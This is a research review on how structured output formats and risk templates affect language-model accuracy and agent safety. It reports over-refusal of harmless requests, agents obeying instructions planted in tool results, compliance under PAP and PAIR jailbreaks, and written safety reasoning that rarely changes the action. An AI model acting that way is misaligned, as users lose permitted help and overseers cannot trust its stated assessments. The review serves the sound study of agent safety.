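Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with closely matched prompts in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4o on eight tasks in JSON, XML and YAML, and found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which are 24 pairs of task and format, each judged at two significance levels. At the usual 5% level, only two pairs showed an effect, and chance alone would produce about one. JSON lowered accuracy at tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised accuracy on the last-letter puzzle from 94.0% to 97.7%.

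A null result of this kind can hide real differences. On questions about running computer systems, GPT-4o scored 25% in prose and 33% in JSON, but the gap was not statistically significant. Several tasks were also easy for GPT-4o, so a format had little room to lower its scores. Yuan and colleagues found that o3, a reasoning model, was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o, and that small models were more sensitive.

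*The Format Tax* is a broader study, in which Lee and colleagues tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate science, logic puzzles and writing, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They define the tax as the score in free text minus the score in the required format. The table shows the average change in accuracy on the three reasoning tasks, in percentage points, with thinking switched off. "Enforced" means constrained decoding was switched on.

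| Model | Format requested | Format enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models have open weights, and all six lost accuracy on average. The three newest closed models lost no accuracy when the prompt only requested a format. The table's one very large loss, for GPT-5.4 nano, comes from formats other than JSON. The model lost 59 points when constrained decoding forced it to answer mathematics problems in XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

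For the open-weight models, most of the loss came from requesting a format in the prompt, and enforcing the format added little. But *Inference for Reasoning Models* found that Llama-3.1-8B lost 25 points from enforcement alone. Schall and de Melo tested eleven models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that enforcement often helped base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, but frequently hurt instruction-tuned models on tasks that required them to generate text.

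Lee and colleagues found that the structured answer was shorter than the free one in 71% of cases, and that correct answers most often became wrong where the length changed most. Requesting a format seems to do harm by shortening or redirecting the visible reasoning. When the model reasoned first and formatted afterwards, most of the loss disappeared. A separate formatting call significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, while a thinking block improved them in 43 and worsened them in 11.

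Thinking didn't prevent the harm to writing, however. In the five models tested, asking for LaTeX lowered prose quality by 4 to 16 points without thinking and by 6 to 17 points with it, even though Lee and colleagues removed the markup before grading. The result may be relevant to risk assessments, which are also prose, although few people would want those in LaTeX.

Structure sometimes improved the reasoning, as supporters of fixed fields would expect. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast gained up to 13 points, apparently because they worked through the constraints more reliably with a template. When OLMo 3.1 32B could answer freely, it guessed without giving any reasoning in 16% of cases, and a required reasoning field stopped this.

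### Heavy forms and weak models

One explanation for the mixed results, proposed in *Capacity, Not Format*, is that a form lowers accuracy when the model has little capacity to spare. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% with or without a long JSON form. Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored 89% in free text, but only 53% with the form.

Half of Haiku's answers in the long form had hit the output limit. When the limit was four times higher, its score recovered to 84%, within five points of free text. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit and still lost 28 points, so lack of space can't be the only cause. As a control, GPT-4o-mini was told to write the same analysis in ordinary prose. It scored 54% that way and 34% with the form, which suggests that the JSON did more harm than the extra instructions.

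The size of the form matters a great deal:

| Required output | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| Answer only | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| One reasoning field, then the answer | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| List of steps, then the answer | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| Long nested form | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

A single reasoning field barely reduced these models' performance. This also reconciles the paper with Lee and colleagues, who found no loss in Claude Haiku 4.5, a model both studies tested. Their forms had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, whereas the paper's long form requires the model to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list every known value and verify each step.

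Two results complicate the claim that strong models are immune. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in any of these studies, got 96% of competition problems right in free text and 91% in JSON. The gap is seven problems out of 133, which chance could explain, and extended thinking narrowed it to about two points. The more troubling result is that Sonnet 4.6 scored 60% and 63% when the author reran it with the long form, down from 93%. The author attributes the drop to a change in the provider's systems, since the other conditions stayed steady, but nobody outside the provider can check that, so Sonnet's immunity to long forms is uncertain until someone repeats the test.

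### When the form steers the answer

A closed list of options can also lead a model to favour one convenient option. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer questions that require facts from more than one document. After each failed attempt, the model diagnosed its mistake and tried again. It wrote the diagnosis freely in one version, while in the other, constrained decoding made it choose one of five error types and then write a rule for correcting the error.

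The model answered 50 of the 100 questions correctly with free diagnoses and 38 with forced ones, a difference just short of conventional significance (p = 0.059). Of the first 100 forced diagnoses, 96 identified the answer's formatting as the problem. For 58 questions, the model repeated that diagnosis until it ran out of attempts, a pattern Zhou calls structure snowballing. Some of those diagnoses may have been right, since Zhou says the checker rejected answers for small differences in wording. But in one case Zhou describes, the model diagnosed a formatting problem twice before finding that it had looked in the wrong passage. A risk field with a short list of hazard types could lead to the same kind of mistake.

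Structure also makes answers a little more ordinary. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used questions with many equally good answers, such as "Name a tree." When models had to reply in a format such as JSON, the average surprisal of their answers (−log₂ of an answer's probability, so higher means more unusual) fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. This is equivalent to the probability of a typical answer rising from about 29% to 33%. Taken individually, only six of the 44 models shifted measurably, all towards the most common answer. The effect is small, but it is a reason to doubt that a JSON field will bring out unusual hazards.

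*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that requiring a set output structure can suppress tool calls in open-weight models. If an agent fills in "affected resources" without first running the command that lists recent readers, it will miss the finance account.

### JSON in what the agent reads

The format of an agent's instructions can also affect its safety. Most agents receive descriptions of their tools in JSON, and *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that these descriptions make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent.

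To find the cause, Pan and colleagues examined the model's internal activity. Earlier research had identified a direction in such activity that separates harmful from harmless requests and is associated with refusal. Pan and colleagues scored each request along this direction and calculated how often a random harmful request would score higher than a random harmless one. The result is 1 if the scores separate the two groups perfectly and 0.5 if they do no better than chance.

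| What Llama-3.1-8B reads with the request | Separation |
|---|---|
| Chatbot prompt only | 0.927 |
| Agent prompt with tool descriptions in JSON | 0.740 |
| The same descriptions in plain text | 0.885 |
| JSON descriptions with nonsense words | 0.776 |

Plain text restored most of the separation, while nonsense words in the JSON restored little, so the layout reduced the separation more than the content did. When Pan and colleagues subtracted the internal shift that JSON produces, the model refused 47.5% of harmful requests, up from 5%.

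Their safeguard, SafeKeep, has the same model read the tool descriptions in plain text and judge whether the request is unsafe. Requests that pass go on to the normal agent, which still uses JSON. Across four models, refusals of harmful requests rose from 24% to 71% on average, compared with 45% when the judging step also used JSON. The success rate of malicious instructions hidden in tool results fell from 26% to 2.5%.

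GPT-5.4-mini, one of the newer models, is an exception. It refused 66% of harmful requests when the judging step used JSON, compared with 57% with plain text. But judging from its overall accuracy, it handled only about 57% of harmless requests properly with JSON, compared with 87% with plain text. The JSON check therefore didn't make this model more permissive, but it did make it worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

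SafeKeep gives only limited support to free-form writing, because the model reads plain text but writes only a single yes or no, which is narrower than any risk template. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate JSON descriptions with taking action. If the same association affects what models write, a risk field might work better if the agent completes it before starting the tool call rather than inside it. Their experiments didn't vary the format of the written assessment, so this remains a guess.

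### Do short risk fields carry the same cost?

None of the studies of output format evaluated entries such as "reversibility" or "who else uses this?" The nearest comparison is the form with one reasoning field, which barely lowered scores even in GPT-4o-mini. A lone rating of low, medium or high is more like the answer-only form, which lowered GPT-4o's score from 56% to 17%. If the agent hasn't reasoned beforehand, the shortest risk field may therefore be the most harmful.

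Many risk fields also require less calculation than a mathematics problem. Choosing between "reversible" and "irreversible" is classification, and Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode did as well as prose or better on classification tasks. With JSON mode, Gemini 1.5 Flash improved markedly at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Naming the affected resources is closer to extracting facts from a document, where results are less predictable. *Lost in Formatting* (2026) found that changing only the output format sometimes shifted extraction scores by more than 40%, and that no format was consistently best.

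The verdict is the field most at risk from a fixed format, because it may depend on a chain of inferences from a read date to a monthly script to a missing report. In *Capacity, Not Format*, a JSON form that took Claude Haiku 4.5 through each option raised its score on law questions by 15 points, but a similar form lowered its score by 13 points on physics questions, which need one step to follow from another.

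For recent closed models, a short template with room for reasoning before the verdict probably reduces accuracy little or not at all. Problems at the edge of a model's ability may be an exception, and the best available estimate of the loss there is Opus 4.7's five-point drop. Open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters lose roughly one to seven points on reasoning tasks when asked for a format, but thinking first recovers most of that. Long forms, answer-only fields and forced tool calls can reduce weaker models' accuracy far more. These losses are a good reason to keep templates short, but not to avoid them. The objection about unforeseen hazards is harder to answer.

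## Does the form change how safely agents act?

Most of the studies so far measured accuracy, but a few experiments varied the form of an assessment and then measured harm. None of them compares strict risk fields with free deliberation in the same tool-using agent, though several are close enough to be informative.

### A separate block for safety

MOSAIC, which Agarwal and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, runs a loop of planning, checking, and then acting or refusing. The agent first writes a plan in a general thinking block. It may then open its safety block to consider dangers such as irreversible effects or risks in recent tool results. It ends the step with a tool call, a final answer or a call to a refusal tool, which stops the run and records a reason. The model alone decides whether to write the safety block's opening tag or go straight to the action.

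The agents learned this loop through reinforcement learning. They made four attempts at each training task, and GPT-4o compared the attempts in pairs and chose the safer and more appropriate one each time. Pairs matter because two attempts can end in the same place after behaving very differently, as when one agent refuses a planted instruction at once and another follows it for several steps before stopping. The full reward for an attempt is

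R = r_align + r_fmt − p_len

An attempt earns one point of r_align for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie, up to three points. Well-formed output earns up to two points of r_fmt. The length penalty is p_len = max(0, (L − 400)/400), where L is the number of tokens in a turn, so a 600-token turn loses half a point.

In one training example, a user asked for recent research on sound therapy. The attempt that found and read a research file scored 2.5 for alignment. A refusal scored 2, higher than two answers from memory, which scored 1 and 0.5, even though the judge's instructions were to penalise refusals of harmless requests.

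Agarwal and colleagues tested the safety block by retraining Qwen2.5-7B with only the general thinking block and the refusal tool. The benchmarks were AgentHarm, which contains 440 malicious tasks with harmless counterparts, and Agent Security Bench, which plants hostile instructions in the user's prompt (direct injection) or in a tool's results (indirect injection).

| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | Trained, thinking block only | Trained, with safety block |
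|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Harm score, all harmful tasks | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Harm score when it didn't refuse | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Harmless tasks refused | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Score on harmless tasks when it didn't refuse | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Direct injections that succeeded | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Indirect injections that succeeded | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
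| Tasks without injection completed | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The 28-point gap in refusals is the best evidence that giving an agent a separate block for safety changes what it does. With 440 tasks, the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of tasks, but the paper gives only one figure per condition, and two training runs of the same model can differ. About half of the gap arose because the agent trained without the block refused less often than the untrained model, which had the block available and wrote a little in it.

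The difference in harm is much smaller, 0.12 versus 0.09. When the agent without the block went ahead with a harmful task, it scored lower for harm, but it also did worse at harmless tasks, so it may simply have been less competent at both.

Under indirect injection, by contrast, attacks succeeded more often with the block (33% of cases) than without it (24%), although the paper's text says that removing the block increases attack success under both kinds of injection. The agent with the block refused in another 61% of cases, so it almost always either obeyed the planted instruction or abandoned the task. The agent without the block did neither in 48% of cases. Some of those runs may have hit the turn limit, but in others the agent presumably ignored the planted instruction and continued the user's task, which is usually the best outcome. When there was no injection at all, the agent completed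 84% of tasks with the block and 94% without it.

The ablation tested only the effect of giving safety its own heading. Both agents wrote free prose, and the prompt without the block still told the agent to evaluate safety and invited it to do so while planning. The result supports giving risk a dedicated place, but it doesn't show whether that place should contain fixed fields.

The reward affected safety about as much as the safety block did. When the judge scored attempts one at a time instead of in pairs, the agent with the block refused 79% of harmful tasks and had a harm score of 0.14. The agent without the block, trained with paired scoring, had a better harm score of 0.12.

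### Three models, one destination

The block looks less important in the other two models. Phi-4 began very cautious and became less safe with training. Its refusals of harmful tasks fell from 94% to 88%, its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09, and direct injections succeeded 28% of the time, up from 19%, but it also refused fewer harmless tasks, 19% instead of 43%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking barely changed on harmful tasks, but it completed 85% of the tasks that contained no injection, up from 44%, largely because it stopped getting stuck in long reasoning loops.

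After training, all three models refused between 87% and 89% of harmful tasks and between 15% and 23% of harmless ones. Yet Qwen2.5 used the safety block on 72% of turns, Phi-4 on 30.5%, and Qwen3 on 0.1%. Because their use of the block differed so much, the reward they shared is a likelier cause of their similar refusal rates than the block is. Qwen3 may have rarely used the block because it already reasoned at length before acting, whereas Qwen2.5 did not.

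*Risky-Bench* (2026), which tested agents on everyday assistance tasks, concluded that explicit reasoning amplifies a model's existing safety tendencies, good or bad. MOSAIC's training instead moved the models' tendencies towards a common middle. Both findings can hold if reasoning alone amplifies a model's tendencies, while training against a judge changes them.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried the MOSAIC loop on GPT-4o and GPT-5. Refusals of harmful tasks rose from zero to 92% for GPT-4o and 91% for GPT-5, and the paper concludes that frontier models need explicit safety checks. But the baseline agents had neither the safety block nor the refusal tool, so the comparison can't show which of the two caused the increase. The baseline zeros may also undercount refusals. GPT-5's baseline harm score was only 0.11, so it can't have carried out most of the harmful tasks in full, and it may have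 declined some in ordinary text that the measure didn't count.

### Long, short and template reasoning

In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests and 100 responses to harmless ones. They varied the form of the reasoning that came before the responses to harmful requests.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long reasoning, first with its default prompt and then with an improved one that told it to assess risks first and refuse harmful requests immediately. GPT-4o wrote the short reasoning, with an instruction to be brief. It also wrote the template reasoning, checking each request against eight fixed categories of harm, from harassment to privacy, before giving a verdict. The last version had empty reasoning followed by a stock refusal.

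The tests used 50 harmful questions, asked plainly and under the PAP and PAIR attacks, and 150 harmless questions that sound alarming. Each cell below gives the average attack success rate, followed by the over-refusal rate, in percent. The three R1 models are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning.

| Reasoning in the training data | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Qwen-32B |
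|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 63.3 / 0.8 | 60.0 / 2.6 | 60.0 / 2.7 | 52.0 / 2.0 |
| Long, default prompt | 38.0 / 2.7 | 36.0 / 1.3 | 58.0 / 2.7 | 31.3 / 0.7 |
| Long, improved prompt | 6.7 / 6.7 | 6.0 / 5.3 | 6.7 / 10.7 | 3.3 / 7.3 |
| Short | 7.3 / 12.0 | 6.0 / 6.7 | 12.7 / 6.0 | 1.3 / 2.7 |
| Template | 4.0 / 10.7 | 7.3 / 6.0 | 2.7 / 14.7 | 2.7 / 6.0 |
| None | 63.3 / 10.0 | 34.7 / 2.0 | 1.3 / 4.0 | 26.7 / 3.3 |

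Three of the four models did far better with some reasoning about safety than with none. The exception, Qwen3-14B, had the lowest attack success of all when it was trained to give stock refusals, but its score on a programming benchmark fell from 63.9% to 25.9%.

The choice between a template and improved long reasoning made much less difference. Qwen3-14B complied with 2.7% of attacks after template training and 6.7% after long reasoning, but template training also raised refusals of harmless questions from 10.7% to 14.7%. Out of 150 attacks and 150 harmless questions, that is six fewer successful attacks and six more needless refusals.

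The fairest comparison is between the template and short reasoning, because GPT-4o wrote both and they were similar in length. Across the four models, 25 of 600 attacks succeeded after template training and 41 after short reasoning. Qwen3-14B accounts for 15 of the 16 extra successes. The other three models combined had 21 successful attacks out of 450 and 34 needless refusals after template training, compared with 22 and 32 after short reasoning. These results suggest that the template made Qwen3-14B more cautious about everything than short reasoning did, but made little difference in the other three models.

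A different teacher model wrote the long reasoning, which further complicates comparisons with it. When Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the improved long reasoning instead of R1, attack success in the 7B model rose from 6.7% to 14.7%. It rose from 7.3% to 14.7% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the short reasoning instead of GPT-4o. Both increases are larger than the gaps between the three successful forms in that model. *ThinkSafe* (2026) also found that results depended on the teacher. Training a small DeepSeek model on data from a small Qwen model raised its average safety score by 14.3 points, but training the Qwen model on the DeepSeek model's data lowered its reasoning performance by 22.6 points.

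### Weak vacillation

Training on R1's default reasoning did so little to make the models safer partly because of a pattern that Zhang and colleagues call weak vacillation. R1 firmly rejects the harmful core of a request, then considers how much of the harmless parts it can still provide. For example, when asked for bomb-making instructions in the voice of a detective, it rules out the instructions but considers writing the scene anyway.

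Text with weak vacillation contains nothing dangerous, so a safety filter lets it through. The filter removed many of the worse examples from the training data, which raised the share with weak vacillation from 33% to 66%. Zhang and colleagues then trained the 7B model on several sets of 250 examples. Attack success was 45% with the filtered set. Removing every other risky pattern didn't lower it, but removing weak vacillation as well reduced it to 21%.

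The finding supports any format that leads quickly to a verdict, such as a template or a short paragraph, because a model that has to state its verdict quickly has less opportunity to rationalise.

It is less clear that agents should learn to stop deliberating so early. An agent clearing a disk might rule out deleting the export directory and then consider compressing it in place, which would break finance's script almost as surely. That looks like weak vacillation. But the right answer, clearing the package cache and asking the user about the exports, also only partly meets the request. Searching for a compromise is dangerous in itself when the request is for a bomb, but for most agents with a legitimate task it is part of doing the job well.

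The chat tests also differ from agents' work in that their hazards were in the requests, and the eight categories fit those hazards well. An agent that checked the request "free some space on the server" against those categories would answer "no" to all eight and proceed.

### One required step

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) fixes the order of the reasoning instead of a list of topics. In every training example, the model restates the problem, writes one sentence on whether the request is harmful and why, and then either stops or solves the problem. The comparison model was trained on 1,000 examples of R1's free reasoning from the SafeChain dataset.

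An 8B model complied with 83.5% of harmful requests before any safety training, 76.5% after training on the free reasoning, and 4.8% after training on the three steps. The model trained on the three steps also refused 14% of harmless requests, compared with less than 1% for the model trained on free reasoning.

But the mix of training examples can have an effect just as large. The structured set contained about 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. In and colleagues also tried 500 harmless requests with the same three steps, and the model complied with 73.8% of harmful requests. If the SafeChain sample contained a similar share of harmless requests, the form of the reasoning may explain little of the gap.

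The ablation is more informative because it changes only one step. Removing the required sentence about harm raised compliance with harmful requests from 4.8% to 15.6% in the 8B model and from 14.3% to 31.5% in a 7B model. Even without that sentence, both models remained far safer than before training, because the remaining examples still taught them to cut their reasoning short when a request was harmful.

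Over-refusal also fell when the models were trained on 3,000 examples instead of 1,000. Both then refused only 2.4% of harmless requests and were no less safe. So the drawbacks of a required assessment in a small experiment may reflect the quantity of training data more than the requirement.

### Room to think, with and without guidance

In March 2025, Anthropic published tests of a "think" tool for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tool takes one free-text thought and adds it to the log without doing anything else, according to the definition reproduced in *The "think" tool* (Willison, 2025). The agent can call it between other tool calls, for instance after reading a customer's booking and before changing it.

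The tests used tau-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers and must follow the company's policies while changing entries in a database. The benchmark measures how often an agent completes a task on one attempt and how often it completes the same task on several attempts in a row.

| Airline tasks | One attempt | All of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 33.2% | 10.0% |
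| Extended thinking | 41.2% | 16.0% |
| Think tool | 40.4% | 10.0% |
| Think tool with guidance | 58.4% | 34.0% |

Anthropic's text gives slightly different figures for single attempts, 37% without thinking and 57% with the guided tool, but the pattern is the same. The agent still wrote free text with the guided tool, but it had instructions to list the rules that applied to the request and check whether it had all the required information, along with examples of such reasoning.

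Giving the agent an open space to think helped somewhat on a single attempt but not on five in a row. Telling it what to think about helped much more. This supports the idea behind fixed fields, that a designer can usefully choose the topics, but it doesn't show that the answers need separate fields. Anthropic didn't test the same guidance with extended thinking, so the tool itself may have contributed little.

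The benchmark is small, with 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks according to *MUA-RL* (2025). The 18-point advantage of guidance amounts to nine airline tasks, which suggests that guidance helps. In the shop, agents scored 81.2% with the unguided tool and 78.3% without the tool, a difference of about three tasks that chance could easily produce. Tau-bench also measures whether agents both follow policy and finish the job, so an agent fails whether it gives up on a booking or wrongly cancels it.

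Anthropic later updated the post to recommend extended thinking over a separate think tool in most cases, because extended thinking had improved. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, goes further and recommends general instructions over prescriptive steps. It says a prompt such as "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a plan written by hand.

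For risky actions, however, the same guide suggests a prompt that tells Claude Opus 4.6 to consider the reversibility and potential impact of its actions and to ask the user before taking steps that are destructive, hard to undo or visible to others. The prompt names the topics to consider but gives the agent no form to fill in. This is a developer's advice about its own models rather than a published experiment, but it fits the tau-bench result better than advice to use either fixed fields or entirely free deliberation would.

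According to the guide, the choice has narrowed since 2025 because thinking is always on in Anthropic's newest models. Developers can add fields to free deliberation in these models, but they can't replace it with a template. The experiments above all used older or much smaller models, and none tested this combination in a current frontier agent.

### The experiment nobody has run

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained the same model on strict risk fields and on free deliberation, with equal data and compute, and compared how much harm the resulting agents did.

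The closest evidence from an agent is *CAREAgent* (2026), which trained models to write doctors' orders and scored them by F1, which penalises both missing and unnecessary orders. Training on records that an agent had produced while working through cases gave an F1 about 19% higher than training on records built from templates. But removing the agent's four fixed stages of reasoning lowered F1 from 31.8 to 25.6, so the best version had fixed stages with freely written contents. Template-built records are probably more repetitive as well as more rigid, so rigidity may not explain the whole difference between the two kinds of record. The study also didn't measure harm.

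Researchers in other fields have already run matched comparisons. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) trained models on the same million mathematics examples, either as raw reasoning or divided into labelled attempts and outcomes. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) trained three versions of an image-reasoning model on the same 9,500 examples and changed only the text the model writes at each tool call.

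A similar experiment on risk would train four agents from the same base model, with the same teacher, the same situations and the same correct action in each situation. The first agent would learn to fill in risk fields before acting, and the second would learn to deliberate freely at about the same length. The third should write free prose after a prompt that lists the same topics as the fields, to show whether any advantage comes from the format or from the hints the fields contain. The fourth would act without a written assessment, to show whether either form helps at all.

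A good study would produce the training text in two ways. In the first, the teacher writes a free assessment and then sorts the same facts into fields. This isolates the effect of the format, but it removes the main advantage that supporters claim for fields, which is that they make the writer think of more. In the second, the teacher writes each version from scratch, which allows for that advantage but means the facts differ as well as the format.

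The length of the free reasoning needs similar care, because a bad choice could by itself determine whether a template wins or loses the comparison. In Qi's function-calling tests, a short template tied with 32 tokens of free reasoning, but 16 tokens beat the template by 7.5 points in the smaller model and by 2 points in the larger one.

If the study used reinforcement learning, researchers should give the judge only the agent's actions and their results. MOSAIC's judge also received the safety blocks. Agarwal and colleagues say this helped training converge, but it could reward an agent for sounding careful. Researchers should also repeat each training run, since one lucky run could be mistaken for an effect of the format.

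The test situations should include harmful requests, planted instructions, and ordinary tasks in which the danger comes from the circumstances, like the spa booking for a pregnant customer. Some hazards should match the template's fields and others should fall outside them. Supporters of fields would expect their agent to do less harm in the first group, and supporters of free deliberation would expect theirs to do less harm in the second, so an average over both could hide two opposite effects. Each hazardous task also needs a harmless version, because otherwise the agent that refuses most often will score best.

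The comparison also needs enough situations. If one form leads to harm in 10% of cases and the other in 5%, detecting that difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 430 independent situations for each form. Zhang and colleagues had 50 harmful questions. Training would take little compute, since In and colleagues fine-tuned an 8B model in about an hour on a single graphics card. Most of the work would go into building several hundred realistic situations with hazards the template's designer hadn't seen.

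## Does the written assessment govern the action?

Comparing templates with free deliberation makes sense only if what an agent writes affects what it does. Sceptics think that the model has often, in effect, decided before it starts writing, and that its assessment, whether in fields or in prose, only reflects that decision.

### Decided at the first token

The best evidence for this view comes from Ri and colleagues, who used a probe, a small statistical model that predicts something from a language model's internal activity. A language model computes a long list of numbers for every token. Ri and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether the final reply would be a refusal from the list for the first token of the thinking, computed before the model had written anything about the request. They tested four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

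The probe distinguished requests the model would refuse from those it would comply with, scoring between 0.84 and 0.95 among harmful requests and among harmless ones. The score is AUROC, the measure Pan and colleagues used, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first word itself carried almost no information. The signal was in the model's internal state and rose sharply as the model finished reading the prompt.

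Predictability alone doesn't make the text idle. If a request always led to the same reasoning, and that reasoning always led to the same reply, a probe could predict the reply perfectly even though the reasoning did all the deciding. Ri and colleagues therefore also intervened on the text. They sampled eight pieces of thinking for each request, cut each one short, and generated eight final replies from what remained. If q is the share of those replies that refuse, then

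4q(1 − q)

measures how open the outcome still is. It equals 1 when the replies split evenly and 0 when they all agree, and tossing a coin for each reply would give 0.875 on average. After the first fifth of the thinking, all four models averaged less than 0.2. A model would score 0.19 if every cut left a 5% chance of the rarer outcome.

The last four fifths of the thinking therefore rarely changed the decision. The first fifth may still affect it, and so may whether the model thinks at all. Turning thinking on reversed the usual decision for 3 to 30% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. But no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. Three became more compliant overall, and GPT-OSS-20B became more cautious.

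In 15 to 34% of runs, the model appeared to deliberate, changing its stance at least once, for example by calling a request harmful and later deciding that it was acceptable. Ri and colleagues cut the text just before and just after each change and generated 100 replies from each version. Between 71 and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the replies, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of replies already agreed. When a change did have an effect, it nearly always moved the replies in the direction of the new stance.

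Ri and colleagues also tested R1-ACT, a 2025 training method from In and colleagues that adds an explicit assessment of harm to the reasoning. The results were much worse than those In and colleagues reported for their three-step training. This may be partly because the requests were unusually hard, with four fifths of them coming from a collection of disguised attacks. Compliance with harmful requests rose in three of the four models, and refusals of harmless requests rose in all four. In GPT-OSS-20B, harmful compliance rose from 27% to 55%. In Qwen3-8B, it fell from 87% to 57%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 6% to 38%. The assessment step clearly affected Qwen3-8B's behaviour, but mostly by making the model more cautious about all requests.

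Placing a short safety reminder at the start of Olmo-3-7B-Think's thinking had a similar effect. The model's compliance with harmful requests fell from 71% to 31%, while its refusals of harmless ones rose from 21% to 49%. The opening words evidently influence the model's behavior, even if they don't help it distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

These were chat models, and each request contained its hazard from the start. An agent clearing a disk has to run a command before it learns that finance reads the export directory, so its internal state at the start of the task can't reflect that fact. It might still decide each step as soon as it has read the latest tool result. *Therefore I am. I Think* reports an early signal for tool calls, which suggests that this can happen. Ri and colleagues' results also come from mid-sized open models, and larger models may use their thinking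 differently.

### Knowing a risk and avoiding it

Agents often fail to act on risks they can recognise. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* reports that models identified the danger in 78% of full records on average, but acted safely in only 13% of cases when they had to continue the task themselves. This gap was no smaller in stronger models. DeepSeek-R1, the only specialised reasoning model tested, identified 88% of the risks and acted safely 16% of the time.

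The test probably makes agents look less safe than they usually are, because the researchers chose situations in which earlier agents had already done something risky. A language model also scored the results, and only its top safety mark counted as a pass. But neither point explains why the same model can recognise a danger in another agent's record and then fail to avoid it when acting.

The paper's remedy is a verifier, a separate call to the same model that criticises the agent's proposed action before it runs. If the verifier finds a risk, the agent has to propose something else. Before the verifier runs, another call, the abstractor, rewrites the situation in general terms, because the models recognised risks best in short descriptions. In one case, where an agent was about to send out financial data, the verifier flagged the range of dates when used without the abstractor, but with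 it flagged that the user had not agreed to share sensitive information at all.

The table gives the share of cases in which the agent acted safely.

| Model | Plain agent | With safety instructions | With verifier and abstractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |
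| Average of eight models | 14.0% | 45.3% | 69.3% |

The verifier raised the average by 55 percentage points over the plain agent and by 24 over safety instructions. Helpfulness ratings were about the same with the verifier as with the instructions. However, all the cases were risky, so the test doesn't measure how often the verifier would block harmless actions.

The verifier had two advantages over the agent's own written assessment. It judged the action without also having to carry it out, and its objections had consequences. The paper didn't test an agent that wrote the same criticism and was then free to ignore it, so it's unclear how much each advantage contributed. DeepSeek-R1 achieved most of the improvement with instructions alone, which suggests that a reasoning model can use its own assessment fairly well when told to make one.

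Newer models show a related gap between judging an action and acting correctly. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested five model families, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 656 office, engineering and healthcare tasks. On single-action cases, three combinations of model and harness were right at least 95% of the time when asked to allow, block or defer a given action. When they worked as agents on the same cases, they completed at most 52% correctly.

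Part of that drop reflects a stricter standard, under which an agent failed if it refunded the right charge without first checking that it was a duplicate. In 37 to 67% of the runs of single-action tasks where an agent acted, it did so before it had all the required evidence. Once an agent had the evidence, nine of the ten combinations got the action right at least 93% of the time. These agents failed mostly by not gathering the evidence rather than by ignoring it.

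### A warning written and overridden

Zhou and colleagues offer the clearest cases of agents ignoring what they had written. In one SEAM task, a colleague called Sam emails a request to order supplies for Frank Doyle, who receives care at home. Sam includes a note that Frank smokes in his armchair and in bed. The supplier's page describes the item as an ointment of 50% white soft paraffin, to be applied all over the body. Paraffin soaks into clothes and bedding and makes them burn more easily, so the order could kill him, but neither the email nor the supplier's page mentions fire.

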